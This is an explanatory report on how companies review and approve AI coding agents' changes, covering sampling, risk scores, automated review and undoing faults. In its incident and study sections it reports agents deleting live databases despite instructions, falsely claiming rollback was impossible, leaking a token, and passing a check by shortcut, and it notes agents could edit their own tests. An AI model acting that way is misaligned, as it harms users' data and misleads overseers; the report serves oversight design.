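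The company can do something similar with a *random reserve*, a fixed number of readings drawn at random from changes that the ranking would skip. Suppose it moves 60 readings from code to record corrections. It averts 7.2 fewer units (60 × 0.12) from code and 0.04 more (60 × 0.0006) from record corrections, so the total falls by about 7 units a week. Reading 100 high-loss changes, 140 code changes and 60 record corrections still averts about 6,017 units. The drop is small because the 60 readings come from code. Taking them from third readings of high-loss changes instead could lower the total by as much as 576 units.

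Sixty readings give only a loose upper limit on the fault rate, however. In a PCAOB example, an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items may conclude that the true rate is probably no higher than 5 percent, while two or more deviations would not support that limit. For the record corrections, 5 percent is 450 faults a week. If reviewers detect only 60 percent of faults, the limit rises to 8.3 percent, or 750 faults a week, although the true average is nine.

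| True fault rate in record corrections | Faults a week | Chance that 60 readings catch at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 4% |
| 1% | 90 | 30% |
| 5% | 450 | 84% |
| 20% | 1,800 | over 99.9% |

The reviewers would therefore miss a tenfold rise in the fault rate in seven weeks out of ten, but would almost certainly notice a collapse. At one unit per fault, the tenfold rise adds 81 units a week and the collapse nearly 1,800, so the reserve is best at detecting the failures that matter most. The reviewers can also pool their results across weeks. Five clean weeks give 300 readings and lower the limit to 1.7 percent at 60 percent detection, provided that the fault rate stayed the same. They could also enlarge the reserve when they find a fault in it, much as some factory inspection rules tighten after a failure.

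### Combining results from the groups

When reviewers read a different share of each group, they can't estimate the fault rate of the whole batch by dividing the faults found by the changes read. Suppose that in one week they find six faults among the 100 high-loss changes, two among 140 code changes and none among 60 record corrections. That is 8 faults in 300 changes, or 2.7 percent, which would suggest 267 faults in the batch. This estimate is far too high because the reviewers read every change in the worst group and fewer than 1 percent of the changes in the best one.

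The remedy is to weight each fault by the number of changes that each reviewed change in its group represents. A high-loss fault counts once, because the reviewers read the whole group. A code fault counts 900/140, or 6.4 times, and a faulty record correction would count 9,000/60, or 150 times. The weighted total is 6 for high-loss changes, 12.9 for code and 0 for record corrections, or about 19 faults. Dividing by the 60 percent detection probability gives about 31, not far from the true average of 37. The PCAOB has auditors do the same calculation, projecting each group's results separately and then adding them to any errors from items they examined in full.

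The weights also make the estimate sensitive to a single fault. One faulty record correction in the reserve would add 150 to the weighted total, or 250 after adjusting for missed faults, raising the estimate from 31 to 281. The company should publish the figure for each group beside the total so that readers can see when one diff accounts for most of it.

If the company wants to measure weekly loss instead of the number of faults, the best sample is quite different. Neyman allocation now multiplies each group's standard deviation by its loss per fault and calls for 285 readings of the high-loss changes, of which there are only 100. Kadane explains that the standard procedure in such cases is to read the whole group and apply the formula again to the others. The result is 100 high-loss changes, 163 code changes and 37 record corrections. This is close to the ranked plan with its reserve, so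 measuring loss and catching faults compete much less for reading time than measuring the number of faults and catching them.

If the samples from all three groups come back clean, adding up their 95 percent upper limits exaggerates the uncertainty. If all three fault rates were at their limits, the chance of three clean samples would be 0.05³, or one in 8,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits gives a more pessimistic result than the intended 5 percent level.

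Ranking changes by their upper limits may also misdirect reviewers. Suppose a fault in either of two kinds of change would cause the same loss, and both kinds have the same low fault rate, but reviewers have read 30 changes of one kind and 300 of the other, all of them sound. The limits are 10 percent and 1 percent, so the less familiar kind would look ten times as dangerous. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cautions that using 95 percent limits to be conservative can backfire in decisions, and recommends an estimate that draws on all the available information. If similar work in the past had one fault in 1,000, and the company gives that history the weight of 1,000 readings, then 60 clean readings lower the estimate to one in 1,060. This kind of best estimate is the one to use for ranking, while the upper limit is useful for showing a manager how high a fault rate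 the sample has not ruled out.

### When thousands of changes are one decision

The calculations so far treat faults as independent. The rule of three requires independent events with a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a business statistics textbook. An agent's changes often don't meet that condition because a single instruction can produce thousands of them.

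If someone tells the agent to store postcodes as numbers, every American postcode that starts with a zero loses the zero, so 02139 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, becomes 2139. That one mistake can make hundreds of records wrong. The Australian Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ASA 315 Appendix 5* (2020) lists applying predefined rules consistently to large volumes of data among the benefits of information technology, but the technology applies a bad rule just as consistently.

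An average fault rate can hide clustered errors. If an agent corrects 9,000 records a week, a fault rate of 0.1 percent could mean nine unrelated errors every week. It could also mean that a flawed instruction ruins all 9,000 records in one week out of 1,000 and the other weeks have no errors. Both cases average nine bad records a week, but in the second, reviewers would see clean samples for 19 years on average before the bad week, and those samples would give them almost no information about the next instruction.

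The strength of the evidence therefore depends more on the number of instructions than on the number of changes. If 300 reviewed changes show no errors but all come from five instructions, and each instruction is either right or wrong for every record it touches, the reviewers have made only five independent observations. The 3/*n* approximation is inaccurate for so small a number, but the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/5), gives an upper 95 percent confidence limit of 45 percent for the share of flawed instructions.

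Changes made under the same instruction are usually partly alike, since an instruction may be wrong for some records and right for others. Survey statisticians adjust for this with the *design effect*, which is roughly 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of changes read per instruction and ρ measures how alike those changes are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical). With ten changes read from each of 30 instructions and ρ at 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 300 readings then provide about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the upper limit on the error rate after a sample with no errors rises from 1 percent to about 5.5 percent. Reading one change from each of 300 instructions would keep the limit at 1 percent, so a random reserve should cover as many instructions as it can.

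A reviewer's misses also depend on one another. A reviewer who doesn't know that American postcodes can start with a zero will approve 60 damaged postcodes as readily as one, so reading all 60 doesn't provide 60 separate chances to spot the fault.

It makes sense, then, to review the instruction itself as a change, along with a few of its results. Suppose 1 percent of instructions that alter 9,000 records are wrong for all of them, and a reviewer is as likely to spot a bad instruction as a bad change. Ten minutes spent on such an instruction then averts 0.01 × 9,000 × 0.6, or 54 units. That is nearly as much as reading a high-loss change averts, and 90,000 times as much as reading one record correction. The ranked plan correctly gave individual corrections a low priority, but a company that followed it without reviewing the instructions would leave a large risk unchecked.

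Dependence does make the other faults easier to trace once somebody has found one. When errors share a feature, such as a location or a type of transaction, *ISA (UK) 530* (2022), from Britain's Financial Reporting Council, notes that an auditor may identify every item with that feature and extend the checks to all of them. A database query could find the damaged postcodes in seconds by listing every four-digit American postcode, so nobody would need to read the records one by one.

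The FRC also restricts when an auditor may dismiss an error as a one-off. It expects such cases to be extremely rare and requires extra checks to establish, with a high degree of certainty, that the rest of the batch is unaffected. A reviewer who finds one wrong postcode should therefore look up the instruction that produced it and check the other records it changed before treating the error as isolated.

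## Risk scores and automated approval in practice

The ranked plan for the invented company used assumed fault rates and losses. A real company has to estimate them for each change as it arrives. It can do this with a *risk score*, a number that ranks changes by how likely they are to cause harm. Meta uses such a score, together with other checks, to merge hundreds of thousands of changes without human approval.

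*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review). In one year, the number of changes per developer at Meta rose by 51 percent, and AI agents accounted for over 80 percent of the rise. The number of significant lines in each change merged by a person rose by 105.9 percent. If both figures describe the same developers, each was sending about three times as much code for review as a year earlier. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

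### From submission to merge

RADAR first separates people's changes from automated ones, which it routes according to their source. Some automated changes come from deterministic transformations, fixed programs that make the same edit wherever a pattern occurs. Others come from transformations in which a language model writes each edit. The rest come from *runbooks*, prepared prompts that Meta's coding agent, RACER, follows for one kind of job, such as removing dead code. RACER merges about 3,000 changes a week, 59 percent of them without revisions by a person.

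Eligibility rules then exclude open-source code, code that falls under financial-reporting law, and anything that needs an additional review. A runbook must have a clean 60-day record and stay within its daily limit, and Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents. Meta also excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that a person sees any change to the testing infrastructure. This precaution is sensible because an agent could take a shortcut by editing the tests that check its own work.

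The next check is the risk score, a machine-learned prediction of whether a change will cause a production incident (a failure in the live service). If the score is low enough, a language model reads the code and sorts each part of the change into safe categories, such as formatting or added logging, or risky ones, such as logic errors and security weaknesses. RADAR accepts the change only if every part falls into a safe category and the model rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. The change then goes through automatic validation. Approved automated changes wait for a set period during which a person can still reject them.

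| Source of the change | Language model reads each change | Risk score must be in the lowest | Daily limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic transformation | No | No limit | No |
| Transformation using a language model | Yes | 20% | No |
| Runbook | Yes | 20%, or 50% if on an approved list | Yes, 10 to 2,000 |
| Person | Yes | 5% | No |

These are typical settings, and each organisation within Meta can choose its own. One has loosened the limit for automated changes so far that the score hardly matters and approval depends mostly on the language model. A person whose change passes may merge it at once and have a colleague review it afterwards. Changes that meet stricter criteria can skip the later review too.

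Meta skips most of the checks for deterministic transformations. Somebody reviews the transformation once, and Meta can then accept everything it produces. This saves effort, as does reviewing one instruction instead of the 9,000 record corrections that follow from it, but an error missed in that one review can affect every change. The rule that turned American postcodes into numbers was deterministic, and to catch the error its reviewer would have had to remember that Massachusetts postcodes start with a zero, which the conversion removes.

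### What a percentile threshold does

Meta expresses its thresholds as percentiles. P20 admits the 20 percent of changes with the lowest risk scores and P50 admits the lowest-scoring half, so a higher number is more permissive.

Adams and colleagues illustrate the score's purpose with the example of flagging 10 percent of changes and catching 60 percent of those that cause incidents. Suppose that ten changes in a batch of 10,000 would each cause an incident. The score flags 1,000 changes, including six of the ten. Among the flagged changes, one in 167 is bad, compared with one in 1,000 in the whole batch. This helps reviewers a great deal, but 994 of the 1,000 changes they read still wouldn't cause an incident. If they recognise 60 percent of the bad changes they read, they stop three or four of the ten incidents. The other four bad changes are among the 9,000 that the score didn't flag.

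A percentile only ranks changes against each other. If the invented company recalculated its percentiles every week, half its changes would qualify at P50 even in a week when an update had made the agent much worse. The company could avoid this by setting the cut-off score in advance, as long as the score responds to whatever has gone wrong.

### What Meta's results can support

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes, up to 25,000 a day, and merged 331,720 of them. RADAR changes were reverted at one third the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate.

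Both rates are per reviewed change, but RADAR merged 62 percent of the changes it reviewed. If the counts cover only reverts and incidents from those merged changes, the rates per merged change would be 1.6 times as high. The differences would still be large, with reverts at about half the rate for other changes and incidents at about one thirty-first.

Selection is a bigger problem, because RADAR picks changes that were already unlikely to cause incidents. In the batch of 10,000, the flagged changes cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the others, before any change in how people review them. If a score put 98 percent of the incident-causing changes in the riskier half, the incident rate in the safer half would be about one-fiftieth of the rate in the riskier half, even if the rest of RADAR had no effect.

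The comparison could look just as good even if removing human review caused more incidents. Suppose low-risk changes cause one incident per 100,000 changes with human review and two without it, while all other changes cause 100. The unreviewed low-risk changes would then have one fiftieth the incident rate of the others, even though removing review had doubled their rate.

Adams and colleagues offer one piece of evidence on what human reviewers would have added. Domain experts went through the incidents, and a footnote reports that none "were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer", which probably means that a reviewer would not have caught them. That would be encouraging, but it relies on the experts judging in hindsight what someone else would have noticed.

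Meta also loosened a threshold from P25 to P50, after which RADAR approved 60.31 percent of eligible changes. The paper concludes that safety did not suffer. However, it compares reverts and incidents only across all 535,290 changes, so readers can't tell whether the newly admitted changes did worse than the earlier ones.

The paper also reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100 percent. If the figure means that human-reviewed changes took 330 percent longer, the reduction was about 77 percent. If they took 3.3 times as long, it was about 70 percent. The reported 35 percent fall in the time that changes spend waiting for review and in review is arithmetically possible. Both figures compare changes picked for being easy with changes in general, and easy changes would probably close faster anyway.

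The paper acknowledges most of these limits. Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random, and its eligibility rules and models may have changed at the same time as the threshold. Engineers fix some faults without declaring an incident and revert some sound changes as a precaution. The estimates of time saved assume that the groups compared would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Meta does not publish the full statistical model.

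### A comparison within low-risk changes

A fairer test compares low-risk changes that people reviewed with low-risk changes that they didn't. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes an experiment that comes close. Vercel, which sells tools of this kind, used a language model to label each pull request in one repository as high or low risk. It hid the labels from engineers at first, then showed them, and finally let low-risk changes merge without a reviewer. It had agreed beforehand to end the experiment if the revert rate went above 5.1 percent (three times the usual rate), rollbacks tripled, or the team turned against the idea.

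None of the 671 low-risk pull requests that skipped review was later reverted, compared with two of the 513 that people reviewed. Vercel concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference. If review had no effect, both reverts would be in the reviewed group by chance about 19 percent of the time. Engineers chose which changes to have reviewed and may have picked the ones they were unsure about, which would make the unreviewed group look safer.

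Randomly assigning low-risk changes to human review or automated approval would prevent selection bias. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of a 0.39 percent revert rate, an experiment would need about 6,000 low-risk changes in each group. Vercel had only 1,184 such changes in total. Meta could gather the required 12,000 in a day, but it would need far more to compare incidents, which are rarer than reverts.

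### Predicting effort

A smaller company may have too few incidents to train a risk score on. It could instead train the score to predict something more common, such as how much work a change will cause its reviewers.

Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, tried to predict review effort for 33,707 agent-written pull requests, using only features visible when each one opened, such as its size and file types. They counted a pull request as high-effort if its number of reviews and comments was in the top fifth. The 20 percent that their model ranked highest contained 69 percent of the high-effort ones.

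The main measure is the chance that the model ranks a random pull request needing a lot of review effort above a random one needing less, where guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.96 on later pull requests and 0.83 on repositories it had not seen. Line count alone scored 0.93 and 0.65, so it predicts nearly as well as the model when past data from the same projects is available, but much less well in a new project.

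Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, tried to predict the actual amount of effort, with weaker results. Their models explained 20 percent of the variation in the number of comments and 12 percent in time to merge. For predicting acceptance, the models scored 0.958 on F1, which combines precision and recall. Always guessing "accepted" scores 0.957, because about 92 percent of the pull requests were accepted.

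Neither study predicts harm. A one-line deletion may attract no comments and still destroy a table. A company that ranks changes by expected loss per minute of reading can use a forecast of effort to help estimate the minutes, but using that forecast as a risk score would mostly send reviewers to the biggest diffs.

### How the Claude Code team assigns approvals

Anthropic's Claude Code team also lets some changes merge without human approval. Claude first runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the diff in a fresh context. Once the pull request is open, several agents look for bugs in parallel and others vote on the findings. A security review runs separately. Any finding blocks the merge until somebody fixes it or closes it with a reason.

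A classifier then assigns a risk tier. @IT lists documentation, wording, internal features and additions behind a flag as low-risk changes, which need no human approval if the automated reviews pass. Ordinary product changes need one approval, and so do changes to sensitive areas such as caching and the automatic updater. The riskiest code needs two. A second classifier can send a change to a human reviewer even when its tier doesn't require one.

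According to Wang and her co-authors, the team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, without any increase in reverts or incidents. That person can be the author, so a change with "one human in the loop" may have had no independent review. The team tracks approvals, comments and waiting time to see how much human effort it uses. It takes a rise in reverts or incidents as a sign that it has only moved the work from review to repair.

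The policy marks a shift within a few months. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* covered the March 2026 launch of the public version of the reviewer, when Anthropic said that approving pull requests was "still a human call". The October process doesn't strictly contradict this, since low-risk changes no longer need anyone's approval, but it means that no person has to look at them.

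Wang and her co-authors report, from the team's own figures, that the number of merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September, while the share later reverted fell by over 40 percent. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by 40 percent, total reverts would have risen by a fifth. Better review could explain the lower share, but so could a larger proportion of trivial changes, or engineers switching off faulty features with a flag instead of reverting the code. The post has no comparison group to distinguish between these explanations.

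Automated review also takes effort and money. InfoQ describes a pull request that went through more than fifty review rounds overnight, with a reviewer spending most of its effort on code that predated the change. ITPro reports that the public version costs $15 to $25 per review. At that price, reviewing the invented company's 900 weekly code changes would cost $13,500 to $22,500 a week.

### Approving single actions

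OpenAI applies automated approval at an earlier point. Its coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can edit and blocks network access. When Codex needs to do something outside those limits, it normally has to ask the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that answers these requests by considering what the user asked for and what damage the action could do.

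In OpenAI's illustration, an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approves 713 of the other 720 and denies seven. After four denials the agent finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it asks the user, who therefore answers three requests instead of 720. The reviewer denied 90.3 percent of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far, for example with irreversible operations that the user hadn't asked for. OpenAI warns that the system does not guarantee security.

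The system decides whether an action may run but doesn't assess the quality of the resulting work. An agent can write a faulty discount rule entirely inside the sandbox without triggering an approval request. Approving actions one at a time also doesn't show their combined effect. A company that uses action approval still needs a way to review the finished changes.

### How good machine reviewers are

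*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.02 million pull requests in 207 open-source projects. The projects moved from human reviewers to language models that comment on code, and then to agents that can also run tools and look up the surrounding code. The time to a decision fell from 8.5 to 6 days per thousand lines in projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, and from 10.4 to 5.9 in projects that adopted agents quickly. Projects that had already relied heavily on the earlier language models saw no significant change.

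Dividing by the number of lines makes large changes look fast, and in the two groups that sped up, agents tended to take part in reviews of larger changes. These figures may therefore overstate the gain for a change of a given size.

Quality didn't improve along with speed. Zhong and colleagues looked for "review smells", warning signs such as a missing description or a decision that takes more than two days. In the periods after AI reviewers arrived, 69 to 76 percent of human-only reviews had at least one smell, compared with 78 to 94 percent for the various combinations of people and AI reviewers. Most of the gap came from a smell called Review Buddies, in which one reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI reviewer that comments on everything will meet that definition automatically. The study didn't count missed defects, so it can't show whether the AI reviewers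 were worse at finding defects.

People's responses to agents' reviews are more worrying. In 75 to 95 percent of the reviews that an agent opened or several agents shared, the agents inspected the change and posted a summary, and the person replied with one short comment. In one case, the person could not reproduce the bug but thought the fix looked reasonable, and the change was merged. An organisation might count this as human review, although the person may have read little beyond the summary.

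Companies' own figures also usually don't measure missed faults. Anthropic reports that its reviewer finds issues in 84 percent of pull requests with over 1,000 changed lines and 31 percent of those with under 50, and that engineers mark less than 1 percent of its findings as incorrect. This suggests that its comments are worth reading, but doesn't show how many faults it misses. Voting doesn't address missed faults either, because verifiers can reject mistaken findings but can't add a bug that no agent reported.

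An author and a reviewer built on the same model may also make the same mistake. If Claude gets a billing rule wrong while writing a change, another copy of Claude may get it wrong in the same way while reviewing it, even with a fresh context. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) points out that every machine reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is Claude. In paddo's own logs, a different model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. This is one developer's record, with no comparison to a second review by Claude, which might also have found some of the bugs. A proper test would plant the same faults in changes by several models and have each model review all of them.

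### Whether human review is redundant

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus goes further and argues that coding agents have made mandatory human review unnecessary. He bases this on three premises and presents no new experiment.

The first premise, that agents can meet every goal of review at lower cost, is plausible but unproven. People often miss deep logical errors, while an agent can read the full files, the tests and the history of the code, and can run its own fix. Monperrus cites studies in which language models wrote review comments about as good as those of trained people, and benchmarks in which agents resolved most of the software problems they were given. But those benchmarks test whether agents can fix reported problems, not whether they notice unreported ones. Monperrus calls for a controlled comparison of how many defects agents and people detect, and concedes that without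 one, claims of superiority either way "rest on proxy evidence".

Review also spreads knowledge of the system. Like the Claude Code team, Monperrus would have agents explain code on demand. He would also use pair programming and design discussions to replace the informal conversations that would disappear, but these take time and so reduce the saving. Meta's paper finds the loss of shared knowledge acceptable so far, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review, but warns that the loss may not remain acceptable as automation expands.

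Monperrus's second premise is that having people review everything agents write won't work, because they can't keep up and end up approving whatever looks right. The evidence for this premise is better. Vercel found that over half of its pull requests had been approved without a comment. In its experiment, only one rollback involved an incident, and it followed a change that the classifier had marked high risk and a person had approved.

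However, reviewers who can't read everything may still do well with a smaller load. After Vercel stopped requiring review of low-risk changes, each reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3 to 27.2 percent. This is what one would expect if overload had been part of the problem, but a before-and-after comparison at one company doesn't prove that the lighter load caused the rise, and raising more concerns doesn't necessarily mean catching more faults.

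The third premise is that human review of routine changes is no longer worth the time it takes. Monperrus cites an estimate that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on review, and expects the defects that only people catch to become rarer as agents improve. He is clearly right about the invented company's record corrections, since reading one averts 0.0006 units of loss, but reading a deletion, schema change or permission change averts 60. The defects that agents miss may also be the ones that depend on knowledge outside the code, such as the forgotten monthly report, and a person with that knowledge would still be worth consulting.

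Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code where a named person must be legally accountable. This is close to what Meta and Anthropic already do, and much depends on how well a classifier separates routine changes from dangerous ones. Vercel's classifier flagged 93 percent of changes affecting data integrity as high risk. The other 7 percent may have been harmless, but if a similar classifier let seven of the invented company's 100 most dangerous changes through unread, the expected loss would be 700 units, nearly four times the loss from all the faults in its other 9,900 changes.

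## Approval beforehand and undoing afterwards

A fault can often be undone after it takes effect. For example, a clerk can put an old postcode back. The invented company's loss figures don't account for this. If undoing always worked, the company could let every change through and repair the bad ones as it found them. Because it doesn't always work, the company needs to know which changes it can really undo, and having an undo button doesn't reliably show that.

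A change is *reversible* if the earlier state still exists, somebody notices the fault in time, the change has not led to anything that cannot be recalled, and undoing it would not destroy good work done since. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set similar requirements for agents' tools, and add that whoever undoes the change must be able to restore the earlier state without another person's help.

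| Change | Does the earlier state survive? | How might the fault come to light? | What is beyond recall? | What could undoing destroy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code edit | Yes, in version control | A test fails | Whatever the code did while it ran | Later edits to the same lines |
| Overwritten address | Only if the database keeps old values | A parcel comes back | A parcel that a stranger kept | A newer address from the customer |
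| Sent payment | Yes, in the ledger | The books don't balance | Money the recipient has spent | Little, since a refund is a new payment |
| Deleted table | Only in a backup | A report fails, perhaps weeks later | Decisions made without the data | Everything entered since the backup |
| Disclosed record | Yes, the record itself is unchanged | Perhaps never | What the recipient has read | Nothing |

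A backup can't undo the disclosure of a record, and only the recipient can return a payment. Waghmare and Sufi call a payment compensable if a further step, such as a refund, leads to an acceptable result at a known cost. They suggest letting agents make restorable changes on their own, but having them ask for approval before compensable ones unless a budget already covers the cost. Agents would ask every time before making changes that are hard to recover from, and would never make irreversible ones on their own.

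The loss of later work is easy to overlook because the undo appears to succeed. Waghmare and Sufi simulated an agent's edit to each of four small text files, followed by a legitimate edit to another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the later edit in all four files. A *three-way merge*, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits changed the same line, it left the conflict for a person to resolve. In Git, the most widely used version control system, undoing the latest commit removed a colleague's newer commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. These were a few hand-picked cases, so they don't show how often this happens.

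### Why reverting code does not restore data

Suppose the agent introduces a faulty discount rule at the invented company. The rule affects 50 orders a day, each from a different customer. For each order, it overwrites the discount stored on the customer's record and issues an invoice that is £20 too low. The rule goes live on the morning of day 1, and a clerk spots it on the evening of day 9.

An engineer can revert the code in a minute, and new orders will then be priced correctly. But 450 customer records will still hold the wrong discount, and 450 invoices will still be too low by a total of £9,000. The rule wrote those values to the database, and version control has no record of them. Replit, whose platform lets people build apps by instructing an agent, warns users that rolling back code does not change live data.

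If the company keeps seven days of database history, which is Replit's default, it can look up the data from the evening of day 2 and find the old discounts of the 350 customers whose records the rule overwrote later. The other 100 records were already wrong by then, so someone has to work out those discounts from old invoices.

None of the invoices existed before the fault, so no backup contains correct versions and the company has to recalculate them. If 50 have not gone out yet, it can correct those before customers see them, and it can replace another 250 that customers have received but not paid. The remaining 150 customers have paid, so the company must ask each of them for another £20 or write off £3,000.

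Restoring the whole database to day 2 would do more harm than the fault did, because it would erase a week of orders and payments, along with the agent's 10,000 other changes, nearly all of which were correct.

### Ways to keep changes reversible

A company can avoid some of these repairs by having the agent work on a *branch* of the data, a separate version that shares all unchanged data with the original. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent adding loyalty tiers to a customer table. The agent opens one branch and adds an empty column, then opens a second branch from the first and fills in the column. Tests show that nearly every customer is in the lowest tier, so the agent opens a third branch from the first and tries other thresholds. When the tests pass, it merges the third branch into the live data and deletes the other two. A company could also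 require a person's approval before the merge.

Existing databases with branches are designed for people who create a few and keep them for a long time, according to *Agentic Data Environments* (2026). But at Neon, which sells such a database, agents created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back 50 times as often, according to *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025). Ang and colleagues found that Neon took 25 times as long as its rival Dolt to create a branch, but Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. No system they tested could handle all their agent workloads at scale.

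Some of those workloads need thousands of short-lived branches, but a company that opens one branch per batch can wait a minute for it. The benchmark also has no other users, which is a bigger problem for reviewers. In a live database, customers keep placing orders while a branch awaits approval, and the merge has to reconcile those orders with the branch's changes.

A branch also can't isolate an email or a payment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Cordon, a system that holds outgoing effects in an outbox and data changes in a shadow copy until both pass validation. Another system, Planarian, lets remote changes go ahead but records a compensating action for each one, to run if the agent has to roll back. Rolling back this way works only if a compensating action exists and succeeds.

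*Point-in-time recovery* repairs live data after a fault. The database keeps a continuous record of its changes and can rebuild its contents as of any second within a set window, which ranges from six hours to 28 days on Replit. Restoring replaces the live data, and users can then go back further but not forward, so a mistyped date could permanently erase changes they meant to keep. It is safer to open the old state on a branch first, as Neon describes Replit doing for previews, and then copy only the records that need repair.

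*Delayed release* leaves time between a decision and its effect. A company might hold an agent's payments until the next afternoon, or hide a deleted table for 48 hours before erasing it. Meta's RADAR also delays approved automated changes. The delay helps only if somebody notices the fault in time. If the deleted table is used only for a monthly report, nobody may notice it is missing within 48 hours.

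*Gradual release* applies a change to a few customers first. If the faulty discount rule had covered only 5 percent of customers, it would have produced about 23 wrong invoices in nine days instead of 450. But suppose the company relies on complaints to find the fault, and one wrong invoice in 450 leads to a complaint. On average, 450 wrong invoices would still go out before the first complaint, over 180 days instead of nine. The number may be even higher, because customers seldom complain about paying too little. Gradual release therefore needs someone to compare the customers under the new rule with the rest.

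Undoing a batch as one unit requires a record of which changes belong to it. Wikidata, a public database that volunteers and bots edit, has a tool for this called EditGroups. To undo a batch, the tool reverses the batch's edits one by one. According to EditGroups' *Reverting batches*, it skips edits it has recorded as already undone, and continues with the rest if a later edit prevents a reversal. Only administrators may undo a batch that created or deleted entries, since otherwise the tool might reverse only part of the batch and leave the new entries in place.

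However, the tool can break. In *Create a Edit group extension* on Wikimedia Phabricator, the tool's developer describes an outage of about two months. Users had tried 105 times to undo 74 batches, containing 93,735 edits, and had succeeded with only three. The developer worried that the tool gave a "false impression that batches can be undone".

Much larger reversals are possible with preparation. Wikimedia Commons' *Mass revert computer-aided tagging* describes how a bot went through all 1,488,983 changes that people had made with a discontinued image-tagging tool. Before reversing a change, the bot checked whether someone had already removed the tag and whether the user had opted out.

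The invented company could store a batch number and the old value with every change. To undo a batch, it would restore the old value only where the record still holds what the agent wrote. Waghmare and Sufi tried this in a small database. The undo restored the right record, but left it alone if someone had changed it after the agent did.

### What went wrong in reported losses

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent when it deleted his live database. The deletion removed records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent falsely reported that it had destroyed every version and could not roll back, but Lemkin recovered the data (Fortune, 2025). According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered the database. On these accounts, none of the four conditions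 failed permanently, and Lemkin nearly lost the data because he believed the earlier state no longer existed.

Lemkin had tried to require prior approval, but only through instructions to the agent. He declared a code freeze and warned it eleven times in capital letters, yet it could still alter the single database shared by the development and live versions of his app. An approval step enforced by the database would probably have prevented the deletion. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones.

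In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and the deletion took nine seconds, Tom's Hardware reported. According to TechSpot, the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, and the cloud provider, Railway, let a single API call wipe the volume without confirmation. The data appeared to be lost, and PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* reports that Railway later recovered the data and broadened its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours.

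Prior approval would probably have helped PocketOS. The error began in a test environment, so an approval prompt that named the live volume should have looked wrong. A backup that the agent's credentials couldn't access would have protected the data even if nobody had read the prompt.

Anthropic's internal incident log includes three more cases:

- An agent misread an instruction to clean up old branches of code and deleted branches on the shared server. The earlier state would survive only if somebody had another copy. Approval would have helped if the prompt had listed the branches.
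- An agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. Nobody can recall a disclosure, although cancelling the token limits the harm. Approval would have helped only if the prompt had made clear that the upload included a token.
- An agent attempted migrations, which change how a database is laid out, on a production database. Had they gone wrong, restoring a backup could have destroyed customers' later entries. Approval would very likely have helped, because a person needs only to see that the target is live to refuse.

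Anthropic now has a model that blocks actions like these. Edits inside a project skip this check because people can review them through version control. The model let through 17 percent (about nine) of the 52 real cases of overreach mentioned earlier. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

### Noticing the fault in time

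Google's *Data Integrity* recommends early detection and rapid repair as the most likely way to avoid permanent loss. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study by Passi and Singh that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, found that early detection can be difficult even for experts who are looking for faults. Passi and Singh did their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well agents did routine scientific tasks, so no live records were at stake. Their cases can't show how common such faults are.

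One task was to compare the speed of fruit flies with a small light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used one fly's speed for the whole group. That fly was close to average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The team discovered the shortcut only by auditing the agent's steps afterwards.

Such audits can take longer than the invented company's ten minutes per change. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer a question about US presidents' birthplaces. A reviewer reading 240 words a minute would need about half an hour to read them.

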